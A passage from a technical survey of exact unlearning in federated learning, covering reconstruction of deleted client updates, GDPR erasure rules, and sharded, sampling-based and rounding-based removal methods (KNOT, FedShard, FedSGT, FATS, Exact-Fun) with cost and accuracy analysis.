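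$$\frac{S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon_t} ,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the privacy budget for round $t$, and a smaller budget gives more protection. As printed, FedADP multiplies by $S$ twice, so any limit below 1 would give less noise than the guarantee requires.

With $S = 1$, $\epsilon_t = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 per parameter. For a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is about 4,800 times as long as the longest possible update. Averaging over 20 clients reduces this to about 1,100 times. A small federation that wants a usable model of that size therefore needs a much larger budget, which protects the clients less. FedADP also raises the budget whenever the loss changes and never lowers it, so later updates carry less noise until the budget reaches a cap. Privacy losses also add up across rounds. Gboard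 avoids most of the damage to the model by adding noise once to the sum of thousands of updates, but this does not protect individual updates in a store.

### What remains after the client's records are gone

Suppose B leaves and the server deletes B's updates. FedRecover needs only the shared models and the remaining clients' updates, so it can still run. Under plain averaging, however, anyone with those records can recalculate what the server deleted. In round 1 the shared model moved from 0 to 3, so A's and B's updates averaged 3. A's was 1, so B's was 5. The same calculation gives 3.5 and 2.75 for the next two rounds. With $K$ equally weighted clients, the missing update is

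$$u_c^t = K\,(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \sum_{k \ne c} u_k^t .$$

If several clients have left, this gives only the sum of their updates. Deleting the intermediate shared models prevents the round-by-round calculation, but FedRecover cannot run without them. Anyone who kept the initial and final models could still work out the total of B's updates, 11.25.

Even when this arithmetic fails, such as when the server takes the median of the updates instead of their average, the other clients' later updates still reflect B because of forward coupling.

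This matters when another client, C, asks to leave a year later. The updated model should match one retrained without B or C. If the server kept the original history, it can replay everyone else's updates, but it has to keep records that B influenced, and possibly B's recoverable updates, until the last removal.

The server could instead save the history of the first rebuild and delete the original. With FedEraser, this achieves almost nothing. Its corrected updates keep the saved lengths, so the new store would again hold 1, 0.5 and 1.25, and the last two depend on what B did. Every later removal would reuse these lengths. With FedRecover, nobody could calculate B's updates from the new shared models by subtraction, but some of B's influence can remain wherever FedRecover's estimates are wrong.

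To make the saved state exact as well as the model, an operator has to retrain without B and record a completely new history. This takes as much work as the retraining the store was meant to avoid, and the operator would have to do it for every request or batch of requests.

### Erasure and storage limits in European law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay in some cases, such as when they withdraw consent and no other legal ground for processing applies. There are exceptions, including for some scientific research. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to report what it has done, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. An operator that handles removals in monthly batches is therefore close to the ordinary one-month limit.

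The right belongs to individuals, so it does not cover every kind of client-level removal. A phone's owner can invoke it, and so can a hospital's patients, but a hospital that leaves a consortium cannot invoke it on its own behalf.

Article 5 lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. Gboard's practice of averaging updates immediately fits this limit easily. A store kept for years is harder to justify. The operator could argue that it needs the history to honour future erasure requests, but it would then be holding data about everyone to save computation when a few people ask for erasure. It would probably have to explain why retraining, or keeping a smaller record such as the update lengths FedEraser uses, would not be enough.

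These rules apply only if the updates are personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises against assuming that the data clients exchange, or the models they produce, are anonymous (EDPS, 2025). Its June 2025 *TechDispatch* on federated learning calls for a technical and legal analysis of each case. One of its main concerns is that attackers could infer sensitive information from gradients or weights.

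The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a similar view of trained models in an opinion of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a trained model does not meet this test, a store of individual updates is even less likely to, since each update comes from one client and has not been averaged with others.

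Removing the identifiers, as Gboard does, makes it harder to link an update to a person, but it also prevents the operator from finding that person's updates after a removal request. Under Article 11, an organisation that can show it cannot identify someone in its data does not have to erase that person's data, unless the person provides information that makes identification possible.

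## Training in separate groups: KNOT, FedShard and FedSGT

Replay methods deal with forward coupling after training. An operator can also limit it beforehand by training shards of clients separately, as the coded-storage system above does, so that only the departing client's shard needs retraining. If the shards never exchange information, the server can combine their models at the end and store one finished model per shard and no client updates.

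Training in separate groups comes from SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021 for models trained in one place. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *FedSGT* that SISA splits the records into shards and trains a separate model on each. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves the model after each slice. To delete a record, the operator goes back to the model saved just before that record's slice and retrains from there. Federated versions divide clients into groups instead of records.

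### When retraining one shard is exact

Let $\theta_s$ be the finished model of shard $s$. The server publishes $F(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S)$, where $F$ may average the parameters or let the models vote on each prediction. If every shard starts from its own random model and trains only on its own clients' data, the shard models are statistically independent, and only one of them depends on client $c$. After $c$ leaves, the server retrains that shard with fresh randomness and applies $F$ again. The shard models and their combination then have the same distribution as after a full retraining without $c$. This meets the stronger guarantee, which covers the saved shard models as well as the published combination.

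In the two-client example, A and B would each form a shard. A alone reaches 1.75 and B alone reaches 8.75, and their average is 5.25, the same as in joint training. When B leaves, the server drops 8.75 and keeps 1.75, exactly what retraining gives. Isolation does not reduce accuracy here because the updates are linear, unlike those in a neural network.

The argument fails if information about the removed client reaches other shards. A starting model that all the clients had trained together for a few rounds would carry such information. A random starting model shared by all shards is harmless, provided the retrained shard starts from that same model. Information would also reach other shards if the server grouped clients by their data or speed, because the removed client may have affected where the others went, or if the stopping rule depended on all the shards.

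Even random assignment can leave a trace of departed clients if the shards must be equal in size. Suppose the server randomly splits 100 clients into ten shards of ten, and two clients then leave the same shard. That shard now has eight clients, which a fresh equal split of the remaining 98 would never produce. If each client instead draws its shard independently at random, the other clients' draws are the same whether or not the departing client ever joined, but the shards will usually be unequal in size. This argument assumes that clients do not decide to leave because of how the published model turned out, since the untouched models would then be an unrepresentative sample of what training can produce.

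Sharding does not make removal exact if the affected shard uses an approximate method. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedShard* that the coded-storage system for shards is still approximate because it speeds up FedEraser inside each shard.

### The cost with 100 clients in ten shards

Suppose 100 clients train for 100 rounds in ten shards of ten, and every client takes part in every round of its shard. The table counts client-rounds, where one client-round is one client training in one round.

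| Removal | Retraining everyone | Retraining affected shards |
|---|---|---|
| One client | 9,900 | 900 |
| Ten clients, one per shard, handled one at a time | 94,500 | 9,000 |
| Ten clients, one per shard, handled together | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Ten random clients, handled together | 9,000 | about 5,700 |

For one removal, sharding cuts the work by a factor of 11, and the 90 clients in other shards do nothing. If ten clients leave from ten different shards and the operator handles the requests together, sharding saves no work. Ten random departures affect 6.7 of the ten shards on average, so sharding saves only about 37%. Sharding therefore works best when removals are rare or urgent, and it loses much of its advantage when the operator handles requests in monthly batches.

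For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, storing ten shard models takes 140 GB, compared with 28 TB for a full history of client updates.

### Why small shards lose accuracy

Each shard's model learns from less data, and with non-IID clients that data may be an unrepresentative mixture. If each client holds images from two classes out of ten, chosen at random, a shard of ten clients lacks any given class with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so it misses about one class on average. A shard of five misses about three. A model trained without a class will not predict it, so its vote always goes to another class. If there are ten shards and only one hospital sees a rare condition, nine of the ten models are trained without that condition and will outvote the one that has examples of it.

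Averaging the parameters of two networks can also produce a model that works worse than either, because the networks may have their internal units in a different order even when they compute the same function. Ordinary federated averaging avoids most of this problem by bringing the clients back to a common model every round, but groups that must stay isolated cannot do that.

FedCIO, a 2023 system that Zhang and colleagues use as their main comparison, closely resembles SISA. It groups clients with similar gradients into clusters, trains each cluster separately, and combines the results once at the end. Similar clients are easier to train together, but the resulting models are one-sided, and Zhang and colleagues found that their quality varied widely on non-IID data. They used only five clusters for ten clients because more clusters reduce FedCIO's accuracy. Clustering by gradients also makes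 the cluster assignments depend on a client that is later removed.

### KNOT: clusters that do not wait for each other

Su and Li (2023), in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning*, designed KNOT for clients that work at very different speeds. In asynchronous federated learning, the server combines updates once a minimum number have arrived, without waiting for the slowest clients. KNOT does this separately within each cluster of clients, so one cluster can retrain from the start while the others continue. When the best cluster's accuracy has passed a threshold and recent accuracies have stabilized, the server merges the clusters' models in a single final round.

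KNOT groups clients by speed and by data. The server times each client's training and measures how far the client's first update $\Delta_k$ points away from the combined first update $\Delta$:

$$S_k = \frac{1 - \cos(\Delta, \Delta_k)}{2}.$$

KNOT gives every cluster a target time and a target value of $S$, and rates each pairing of client and cluster by its distance from those targets. An optimisation program then assigns clients to clusters so that the largest distance is as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on, which takes less than a second. With 100 clients and five clusters, the size limits allow between 10 and 50 clients per cluster, so removing one client could still require half the federation to retrain.

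KNOT is not exact by the definition used here, although *Forgetting to Witness* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) lists it among the exact methods. The removed client contributed to the combined first update that the server used to assess every other client, and it took up a place under the size limits, so some of the others might have joined different clusters without it. The stopping rule also depends on all the clusters. These remaining effects are probably small compared with the influence that full retraining of the cluster removes, but no one has bounded them.

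Su and Li measured how long training took to reach a target when one client (two in the language task) erased its data partway through. The last three columns compare each method with asynchronous training without clusters, which had to retrain from scratch.

| Task | Target | No clusters (s) | FedEraser | Random clusters | KNOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 75% accuracy | 2,036 | 2% slower | 73% faster | 85% faster |
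| FEMNIST characters | 60% accuracy | 4,272 | 10% faster | 45% faster | 52% faster |
| Purchase-100 records | 63.5% accuracy | 2,381 | 19% faster | 61% faster | 64% faster |
| Shakespeare text | perplexity 37.5 | 16,293 | failed | 27% faster | 33% faster |

Ordinary federated averaging needed 4,426 seconds on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain comes from clustering itself, since random clusters, which do not depend on the clients' behaviour, reduce it by only 3 to 12 points. According to the documentation of Plato, the framework in which Su and Li built KNOT, the optimised assignment is optional. An operator who wants exact removal can leave it off and fix the number of rounds in advance.

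The times include the original training as well as the removal, so they do not measure how long a removal takes by itself. Every method stops at the same target, so the times also do not measure how much accuracy is lost by isolating the clusters. In one trial with 100 clients in five random clusters, the merged model reached a final accuracy of 90% on MNIST digits, although small networks usually exceed 98%. The clients' data differed only mildly. Su and Li give no storage figures, but the server would have to keep the five cluster models to handle a removal after the final merge.

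### FedShard: merging the shards in stages

FedShard, which Wen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, starts with small shards and merges them until all clients train together. With 27 clients and a merging rate of $R = 3$, nine shards of three clients train first. The server then combines them into three shards of nine, and then into one shard of 27. Each merged shard starts training from the average of the models its smaller shards produced, and the server saves every shard's finished model. When a client leaves, the server retrains the one shard that contains it at each stage and reuses the saved models of the others.

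Wen and colleagues prove by induction that this is exact.

1. In the first stage, the departing client belongs to one shard. All the other shards start from random models and train on other clients' data, so the client has not affected them.
2. Suppose that at some stage the client has affected only its own shard. That shard goes into just one shard of the next stage. Every other shard of the next stage starts from unaffected models and trains on unaffected data, so the client has not affected it either.
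3. The claim therefore holds at every stage, and the server can reuse all the saved models outside the client's path.

The proof covers data and starting models but leaves out two decisions the server makes during training. The server chooses which shards to merge by comparing the direction of each shard's model with the overall average, and it merges shards whose models point in different directions. It also sets the number of rounds based on how much the members of a shard differ. The departing client affects the average, so it may have affected merges and round counts throughout the tree. During a removal, FedShard reuses the old tree and round counts, so the result matches retraining only if one treats them as given.

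Replacing these decisions with random merges and fixed rounds would repair the proof, but Wen and colleagues found that accuracy depends on them. They trained a small network on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 32 clients and $R = 2$. Without either rule, accuracy dropped sharply after each merge. It reached 56.3% with the merging rule alone and 64.14% with both rules, compared with 62.92% for ordinary federated averaging. The printed formula for the number of rounds cannot be the one they used, because it takes the reciprocal of a number between 0 and 1 and would give every shard at least the intended maximum.

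FedShard avoids the accuracy cost of isolation because the last stage trains all the clients together. For the same reason, every remaining client has to take part in every removal. If $K$ clients train for $T$ rounds in each of $P = \log_R K$ stages, training takes $P K T$ client-rounds, while a removal takes

$$T\,(R + R^2 + \dots + R^P) \approx K T\,\frac{R}{R-1}.$$

A removal is therefore about $P(R-1)/R$ times faster than repeating the staged training. For 100 clients and $R = 10$, the speed-up is 1.8, compared with 11 for ten isolated shards. On CIFAR-10 with $R = 2$, the measured speed-ups are lower than the formula predicts, especially with few clients.

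| Clients | Retraining by federated averaging (s) | FedEraser (s) | FedShard (s) | FedShard speed-up | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 763 | 223 | 562 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 1,588 | 418 | 1,042 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 256 | 6,133 | 2,011 | 2,295 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 512 | 13,459 | 4,167 | 3,361 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

One likely reason is that the formula compares a removal with FedShard's own long schedule, while the experiments compare it with federated averaging, which may need fewer rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, FedShard saved only 2% with 64 clients. The removal appears effective in a membership inference test on CIFAR-10, where the attack's F1 score fell from 91.4 on the original model to 35.0 after removal, close to the 34.2 for a retrained model.

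Wen and colleagues also want removal to take about the same amount of work whoever leaves, so that the prospect of a laborious exit doesn't deter anyone from joining. All paths through the tree have the same number of stages, which keeps the amounts of work similar. They measure fairness by the variance of the removal times, weighted by each client's contribution, with lower scores being fairer. With 512 clients on CIFAR-10, FedShard scored 10.9, ordinary retraining 75.6, and FATS, which retrains only if it had sampled the departing client, 1,082. The scale is unclear. If the times were in seconds, a score of 10.9 would mean that they differed by less than a minute, yet the average varied by about 140 seconds between repeated runs. FedShard is probably still fairer than FATS, because the gap between their scores is so large.

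The server saves one model per shard at every stage, at most about $K + P$ models. For 512 clients merged in pairs, this is 511 models, or about 3.4 GB for the 1.66-million-parameter network mentioned earlier. For the 20 organisations with a 7-billion-parameter model, it would be 21 models, or 294 GB. A higher merging rate reduces the number of models, to 73 for 512 clients with $R = 8$.

### FedSGT: switching off adapters

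FedSGT makes removal nearly instant by doing more work during training. Zhang and colleagues train only adapters on a frozen pretrained model. Each client splits its data into slices. The server shuffles all the slices into $L$ equal-sized groups, so one client's data can end up in several groups.

The server trains the first adapter on group 1, then freezes it and trains a second adapter on groups 1 and 2 together, and so on until adapter $L$ has trained on every group. Removing group $k$ means switching off adapter $k$ and all later ones, since only those adapters trained on it. Removing the first group would therefore leave no adapters, so FedSGT trains several sequences with the groups in rotated orders. The table shows which groups' adapters remain in each sequence in an example with four groups.

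| Training order | After removing group 3 | After also removing group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | none |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 4 |

After one removal, the last sequence still uses all the remaining data. After a second removal, groups 2 and 4 are still valid, but no sequence begins with that pair, so the best available model has learned from only one of them. To always have a sequence that uses all the remaining groups, the server would need 6 sequences for four groups and 252 for ten.

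The server stores $B$ sequences of $L$ adapters, or $B \times L$ in total, which is 100 with the default of ten groups and ten sequences. Zhang and colleagues give no size in bytes, but with the 20 MB adapter from the earlier example, the total would be 2 GB, a twentieth of the 40 GB needed to store the updates of 20 organisations. By default, FedSGT combines the predictions of every surviving sequence, so answering one query can require running the large model ten times.

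The number of removals FedSGT can absorb follows from the first position in each sequence. The system fails once removals have hit the first group of every sequence, and there are $B' = \min(L, B)$ such groups. If each request hits a random group, the first hit on one of them takes $L/B'$ requests on average, the next new one $L/(B'-1)$, and the last one $L$. The expected total is

$$L\left(\frac{1}{B'} + \frac{1}{B'-1} + \dots + 1\right) = L\,H_{B'},$$

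where $H_{B'}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/B'$. For ten groups and ten sequences, this is 29.3 requests. A single sequence would last ten, and more than ten sequences would add nothing. By the same reasoning, FedCIO with five clusters lasts 11.4 requests if the server puts off all retraining.

A system can keep working after an unlearning request and still lose much of its training data. Zhang and colleagues give formulas for the share of the data used by the longest surviving sequence in FedSGT and by the unaffected clusters in FedCIO.

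| Requests so far | FedSGT | FedCIO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |

FedSGT's advantage is clear after the first request, disappears by the third, and returns later. In these experiments, each request covered only 100 records, so most of the data that dropped out belonged to people who never asked to leave.

This also affects the kind of exactness FedSGT offers. The random grouping and the frozen pretrained model do not depend on the clients, so the surviving adapters contain no trace of the removed group. But full retraining would train new adapters on all the remaining data, and the resulting model would have a different distribution from the shortened sequences. The shortened sequences match retraining only if the training rule ends each sequence at the first group with missing data.

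The experiments used ten clients, ten sequences and five slices per client. A vision model (ViT-Base) was trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a language model (RoBERTa-large) on four text-classification tasks. On IID data, accuracy was close to that of federated averaging, at about 97.5% on CIFAR-10. On non-IID data, it was higher than with federated averaging on most tasks. Mixed groups probably help because each one resembles the whole dataset, unlike FedCIO's clusters of similar clients.

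Training FedSGT on CIFAR-10 took 41 hours, compared with 68 for federated averaging and 31 for FedCIO. This comparison favors FedSGT, because in Zhang and colleagues' cost analysis the baselines train ten adapters' worth of parameters in every round. For each local epoch, FedSGT's ten sequences take 55 passes over the data, while federated averaging of a single adapter would take 10. A client with two slices also takes part in about 71 rounds, compared with 12 for FedCIO, though it sends much less in each.

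The figure of 29 requests assumes that each one affects a single group. When a whole client leaves, all its slices must be removed at once. With five slices per client, a departure affects about four of the ten groups, so the system would last for roughly six departures. With one slice per client, a departure affects only one group, but the groups are less evenly mixed. On non-IID CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.0% with one slice per client and 90.5% with five.

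## FATS: retraining only when the removed client was sampled

If a client never took part in training, there is nothing to remove from the model. This is common in a large federation, because the server picks only a few clients in each round and may never pick most of them. Tao and colleagues built FATS (federated averaging with total variation stability) on this observation. All clients train a single model, with the server sampling few clients and each client sampling few of its records. When a client asks to leave, the server keeps the model unchanged if it never picked that client. Otherwise, it returns to the first round the client joined and retrains from there with the remaining clients.

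### How often a removal triggers retraining

Suppose a federation has $M$ clients and the server makes $K$ random picks in each of $R$ rounds. FATS lets it pick the same client more than once, even within a round. Each pick lands on a given client with probability $1/M$, so the average number of picks per client is

$$\rho_C = \frac{K R}{M}.$$

The chance that a client is picked at least once cannot exceed this average. With 3,550 clients, 10 picks per round and 100 rounds, $\rho_C$ is 1,000/3,550, so at most about 28% of single removals trigger retraining. The exact chance, $1-(1-1/3550)^{1000}$, is lower, at 24.6%, because some clients are picked more than once. Retraining usually starts partway through the 100 rounds, so the server repeats about 13 of them per removal on average.

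| Federation | Picks per round | Rounds | $\rho_C$ | Chance of retraining | Average rounds repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million phones | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 5 |
| 3,550 clients | 10 | 100 | 0.28 | 24.6% | 13 |
| 3,550 clients | 10 | 350 | 0.99 | 62.7% | 128 |
| 20 organisations | 5 | 100 | 25 | almost 100% | 97 |
| 20 organisations, all in every round | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |

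The last row is plain retraining. If every client joins every round, every removal makes the server retrain from round 1, as in the A and B example. FATS is therefore of little use to a consortium of twenty hospitals. To keep $\rho_C$ at 0.28, all twenty together could take part only five or six times. FATS suits phones better, but its advantage also disappears there if training is long. With 6,500 phones per round, as in Gboard, $\rho_C$ reaches 1 after about 120 rounds for a population of 0.8 million and after about 2,550 rounds for 16.6 million.

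Handling requests in batches also reduces FATS's advantage over retraining from scratch. If ten of the 3,550 clients leave together, the chance that the server picked at least one of them in 100 rounds is 94%, and FATS repeats 67 rounds on average, only a third fewer than retraining once from scratch. Batching still saves work, because ten separate removals would repeat about 130 rounds in total.

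These figures assume that the clients who leave are typical. A client that knows the server never picked it has little reason to ask for removal. If only picked clients ask, every request triggers retraining, and FATS saves only the rounds before the client first took part.

### Why the kept model has the right distribution

Suppose there are three clients, A, B and C, and one is picked at random to train in each of two rounds. The nine possible histories, from AA to CC, are equally likely. After the second round, C leaves.

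| What happened to C | Chance | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Never picked | 4/9 | Keeps the model |
| First picked in round 2 | 2/9 | Keeps round 1 and repeats round 2 |
| First picked in round 1 | 3/9 | Repeats both rounds |

In the first row, the possible histories are AA, AB, BA and BB, each with probability one quarter, the same as when retraining with only A and B. In the second row, round 1 sampled A or B with equal probability and the server redraws round 2 from A and B, so each of the four histories again has probability one quarter. In the third row, the server retrains with only A and B. The final model therefore has the same distribution as one retrained without C, regardless of whether or when C was sampled.

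The argument works for any number of clients. A pick that did not land on C was equally likely to land on any other client, as it would be in a federation without C. The rest of training depends only on which clients the server picked. The saved lists and models are also distributed as they would be without C, provided the server overwrites everything from the restart onwards. FATS therefore meets the stronger guarantee, which covers the saved state.

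The number of picks per round, $K$, has to stay fixed as clients leave. Tao and colleagues calculate $K$ from the chosen $\rho_C$ and the current number of clients. After 200 of the 3,550 clients had left, this rule would give 9.4 picks per round instead of 10, so retraining from scratch might use nine while the kept model had used ten. The proof avoids this by comparing training runs with the same $K$. As with sharding, the number of rounds must also be fixed in advance.

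Removal requests must again be independent of how training turned out, a condition that Yin and colleagues state for their successor to FATS. Suppose C dislikes only the model that A trained in both rounds, and leaves only if that model is published. The server would then keep AA after every removal, whereas retraining without C would produce AA only a quarter of the time.

### Total variation distance

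How rarely can a server retrain and still remove a record exactly? Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, answered this for models trained in one place. Let $P$ be the distribution of the model trained with the record and $Q$ the distribution without it. Their total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set $S$ of outcomes:

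$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_S |P(S) - Q(S)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It is the smallest $\delta$ for which the certified unlearning guarantee holds with $\epsilon = 0$.

Suppose training can produce only two models, X and Y. With the record, each has a probability of 50%. Without it, X has 60% and Y has 40%, so the total variation distance is 0.1. To unlearn the record, the server keeps the model if it is X and switches to X 20% of the time if it is Y. The final model is then X in 50% + 20% × 50% = 60% of cases, exactly as after retraining, and the server has changed the model in only 10% of cases. This is the minimum, because the chance of Y has to fall from 50% to 40%.

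Ullah and colleagues count one unit of computing when the server changes the model and none when it keeps it. The lowest possible expected amount of computing is then the total variation distance between the distributions of models trained on the data before and after the deletion. They call an algorithm $\rho$-TV-stable if this distance is at most $\rho$ whichever single record changes. The operator has to make the algorithm stable before training, since nobody knows in advance who will leave.

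Nobody can calculate the probability of each possible neural network, so a server cannot apply the X and Y rule to networks directly. FATS applies the idea to the server's picks, whose probabilities are known. In the three-client example, histories that include C have a total probability of 5/9 when C is in the federation and zero when it is not. The distance between the two distributions of histories is therefore 5/9, which is also the share of removals that trigger retraining. In general, this distance is the probability that the server ever picked the client, which is at most $\rho_C$. Different histories can lead to similar models, so the distance between the distributions of models may be smaller, but FATS cannot use this to retrain less.

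### What stability costs in accuracy

FATS treats single records in the same way. If each client has $N$ records and takes $E$ local steps per round with batches of $b$ records, training uses each record

$$\rho_S = \frac{K R E\, b}{M N}$$

times on average, and at most this share of single-record removals triggers retraining. In the 100-round example, if each client has 1,000 records and takes ten steps with batches of ten, $\rho_S$ is 2.8%.

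Tao and colleagues bound the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero when no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss. The main part of the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho_S M N}} .$$

The quantity under the root equals $KREb$, the total number of record uses in training, so this part of the bound shrinks only if training processes more data. Extra rounds don't help if $\rho_S$ is fixed, because each round must then use fewer records. Cutting $\rho_S to a quarter of its value reduces the computation needed for removal but doubles this part of the bound. Tao and colleagues conclude that stability necessarily requires giving up some accuracy, because a very accurate model would differ too much between similar datasets.

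Ullah and colleagues prove a similar limit for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. With $n$ records, any $\rho$-TV-stable algorithm has an error of at least order $1/(\rho n)$ on some problems. If $\rho$ is far below $1/n$, replacing all the records one by one would hardly change the output, so the model cannot have learned much from them.

Setting $\rho_S = 1$ corresponds to a single pass over the whole federation's data. Neural networks often train for many passes, which makes the chance that a given record was never used close to zero. A low $\rho_C$ means that many clients contribute nothing to the model, about 2,680 of the 3,550 in the 100-round example.

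The main term of the bound does not contain $\rho_C$, because fewer clients with larger batches process the same amount of data. On Fashion-MNIST, however, accuracy rose with $\rho_C$ and levelled off above about 0.5, while removal time kept increasing. Tao and colleagues therefore suggest a value near 0.5, at which about 39% of single removals would trigger retraining.

### What the server and the clients store

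In the basic version of FATS, the server stores the list of sampled clients and the global model from every round. Each client stores its batches and its local model after every local step. For the 1.66-million-parameter network, 100 global models take up about 670 MB, a tenth of the 6.7 GB needed for all 1,000 client updates. A client that trains for 20 local steps in one round stores 133 MB of local models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same client would need 280 GB.

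The clients save models only so that the server can restart in the middle of a round after a record is removed. Restarting from the beginning of that round would also be exact, and would require each client to remember only the round in which it first used each record.

Tao and colleagues also describe a version that needs less storage. The server keeps the current model and one yes-or-no flag per client, and each client keeps the current model and one flag per record. The flags for 3,550 clients take up 444 bytes, and storage no longer grows with the number of rounds. However, every triggered retraining has to start from round 1. In the 100-round example, the average removal would repeat about 25 rounds instead of 13, so storing the 670 MB of saved models avoids repeating about 12 rounds per removal.

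FATS needs the average of the clients' models but not the individual models, so it could run with secure aggregation. It also needs a record of who took part, and Gboard's servers deliberately do not keep one. A phone could keep its own record and send it to the server when leaving, but the server would have to trust that record.

### Experiments on six datasets

Tao and colleagues compared FATS with retraining from scratch and with a faster approximate retraining method. They used four standard image datasets and two datasets already divided by user, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Shakespeare (lines from his plays). Before any removal, FATS was about as accurate as federated averaging, and more accurate on FEMNIST and Shakespeare.

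They then removed five or ten clients or records at once, because a single removal might not have triggered retraining, leaving nothing to compare. Accuracy fell less with FATS than with the other methods and recovered sooner. Both results are expected when retraining resumes from a partly trained model, so these tests mostly measure the benefit of the late restart.

In a separate FEMNIST experiment on removing clients, FATS never needed more than half the training steps of full retraining, even when $\rho_C$ was close to 1. This fits the calculation above, since at $\rho_C = 1$ the server should repeat about 37% of the rounds on average. Unlearning time rose as simultaneous requests increased from one to ten, and as more clients took part in each round.

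The membership inference test was correct 48.3% to 53.3% of the time after FATS and 47.9% to 50.1% of the time after full retraining, both close to random guessing. But Tao and colleagues do not report the test's accuracy on the models before removal, so it may have been too weak to detect anything, and the claim of exact removal depends on the proof.

Yin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FATS, tested a similar method under conditions that suit it poorly. Training on CIFAR-10 for 300 rounds, with ten of 100 clients in each round, uses each image about 19 times on average. Over a series of removals, looking up which records had been used cut the total time by only 2.2% compared with retraining. It cut the time by 22.5% in a shorter, 30-round run that fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters.

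Their second version adds random noise so that the server can sometimes keep a step that used the removed record. The client recomputes the step with a substitute record, then keeps the old noisy result with a probability that depends on how likely the step was to produce it with each record, as in the X and Y example. This raised the savings to 12.4% and 56.1%, and removal is still exact. To reduce traffic, the clients estimate gradients from changes in the loss and send only 4,096 numbers per round, however large the model. However, the CIFAR-10 models reached only about 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

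### Exact-Fun: rounding small changes away

*Exact-Fun* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes training stable by rounding instead of sampling. Every client takes part in every round with all its data, and the server rounds each parameter of the averaged model to the nearest multiple of a step $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an average of 0.62 becomes 0.6. If removing some records changes the average to 0.63, it still rounds to 0.6. When every parameter rounds to the same value as before, the next round starts from the same model.

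When a client asks to remove some of its records, it computes the gradient on those records alone for each saved round and derives the update it would have sent without them. The server recalculates the average and rounds it. If the result matches the saved rounded model in every round, the final model is the one that retraining from the same starting point would give. Otherwise, the server retrains from the first round where they differ.

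The published procedure has two gaps. First, its formula for the new average leaves the client's old local model with a weight equal to the removed records' share of all the data. If a client removes 2 of the federation's 100 records, its old model keeps a weight of 2%, so the comparison can pass when it should fail. The server can calculate the correct average from information it has already saved. Second, the server should save the new unrounded averages, because the old ones still reflect the removed records and would distort the next removal.

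The table shows results on Fashion-MNIST. The speed-ups are relative to retraining and apply when 10% of the data is removed.

| Rounding step $\alpha$ | Speed-up | Membership inference accuracy on removed records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.0 | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 6.5 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 13.4 | 52.3% |
| 0.02 | 11,863 | 56.2% |
| Retrained model | 1 | 51.5% |

A speed-up in the thousands means the server only checked the saved rounds and never retrained. The speed-up depends heavily on how much data is removed. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it was 10,620 for 5% of the data, 13.4 for 10% and 2.1 for 20%.

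Xiong and colleagues also give a formula for the chance of retraining. If removal can move each of $d$ parameters by up to $B$, and $B$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the chance is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{B}{2\alpha}\right)^d .$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $B = 10^{-6}$, this gives 5% for a model with 1,000 parameters and almost 100% for one with 1.66 million. The experiments show far less retraining, probably because the formula assumes that a parameter can lie anywhere between two rounding points. But each round starts from a rounded model, so a parameter that moves by less than $\alpha/2$ rounds back to its old value with or without the removed records.

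The same effect limits what the model can learn, because a parameter that needs many small moves in the same direction never moves. Xiong and colleagues found that test accuracy fell as $\alpha$ increased. Exactness here means equality with retraining under the same rounding rule.

Xiong and colleagues exclude the case where a whole client leaves. Because every client trains in every round, removing one would change the average from round 1 onwards. Unless the rounding were very coarse, at least one parameter would probably round differently early on, and the server would have to repeat almost all of the training.

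## Exact removal from compact saved statistics

FATS and Exact-Fun retrain only when a removal affects the model. For one kind of model, the server never has to retrain, because it can compute the best parameters directly from sums over the clients' records. To remove a client, the server subtracts that client's share from the sums and solves for the parameters again. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) describes such a system, in which the clients share a large pretrained network that never changes and train only a final layer, called the head, on its outputs.

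### Solving for the head

The frozen network turns each record into a list of $d$ numbers, its features. The head is a matrix $W$ that turns the features into one score per class. Let $F$ hold the features, one row per record, and let $Y$ hold the labels, with a 1 in the column of the record's class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression chooses the $W$ that minimises

$$\|Y - FW\|^2 + \gamma \|W\|^2 .$$

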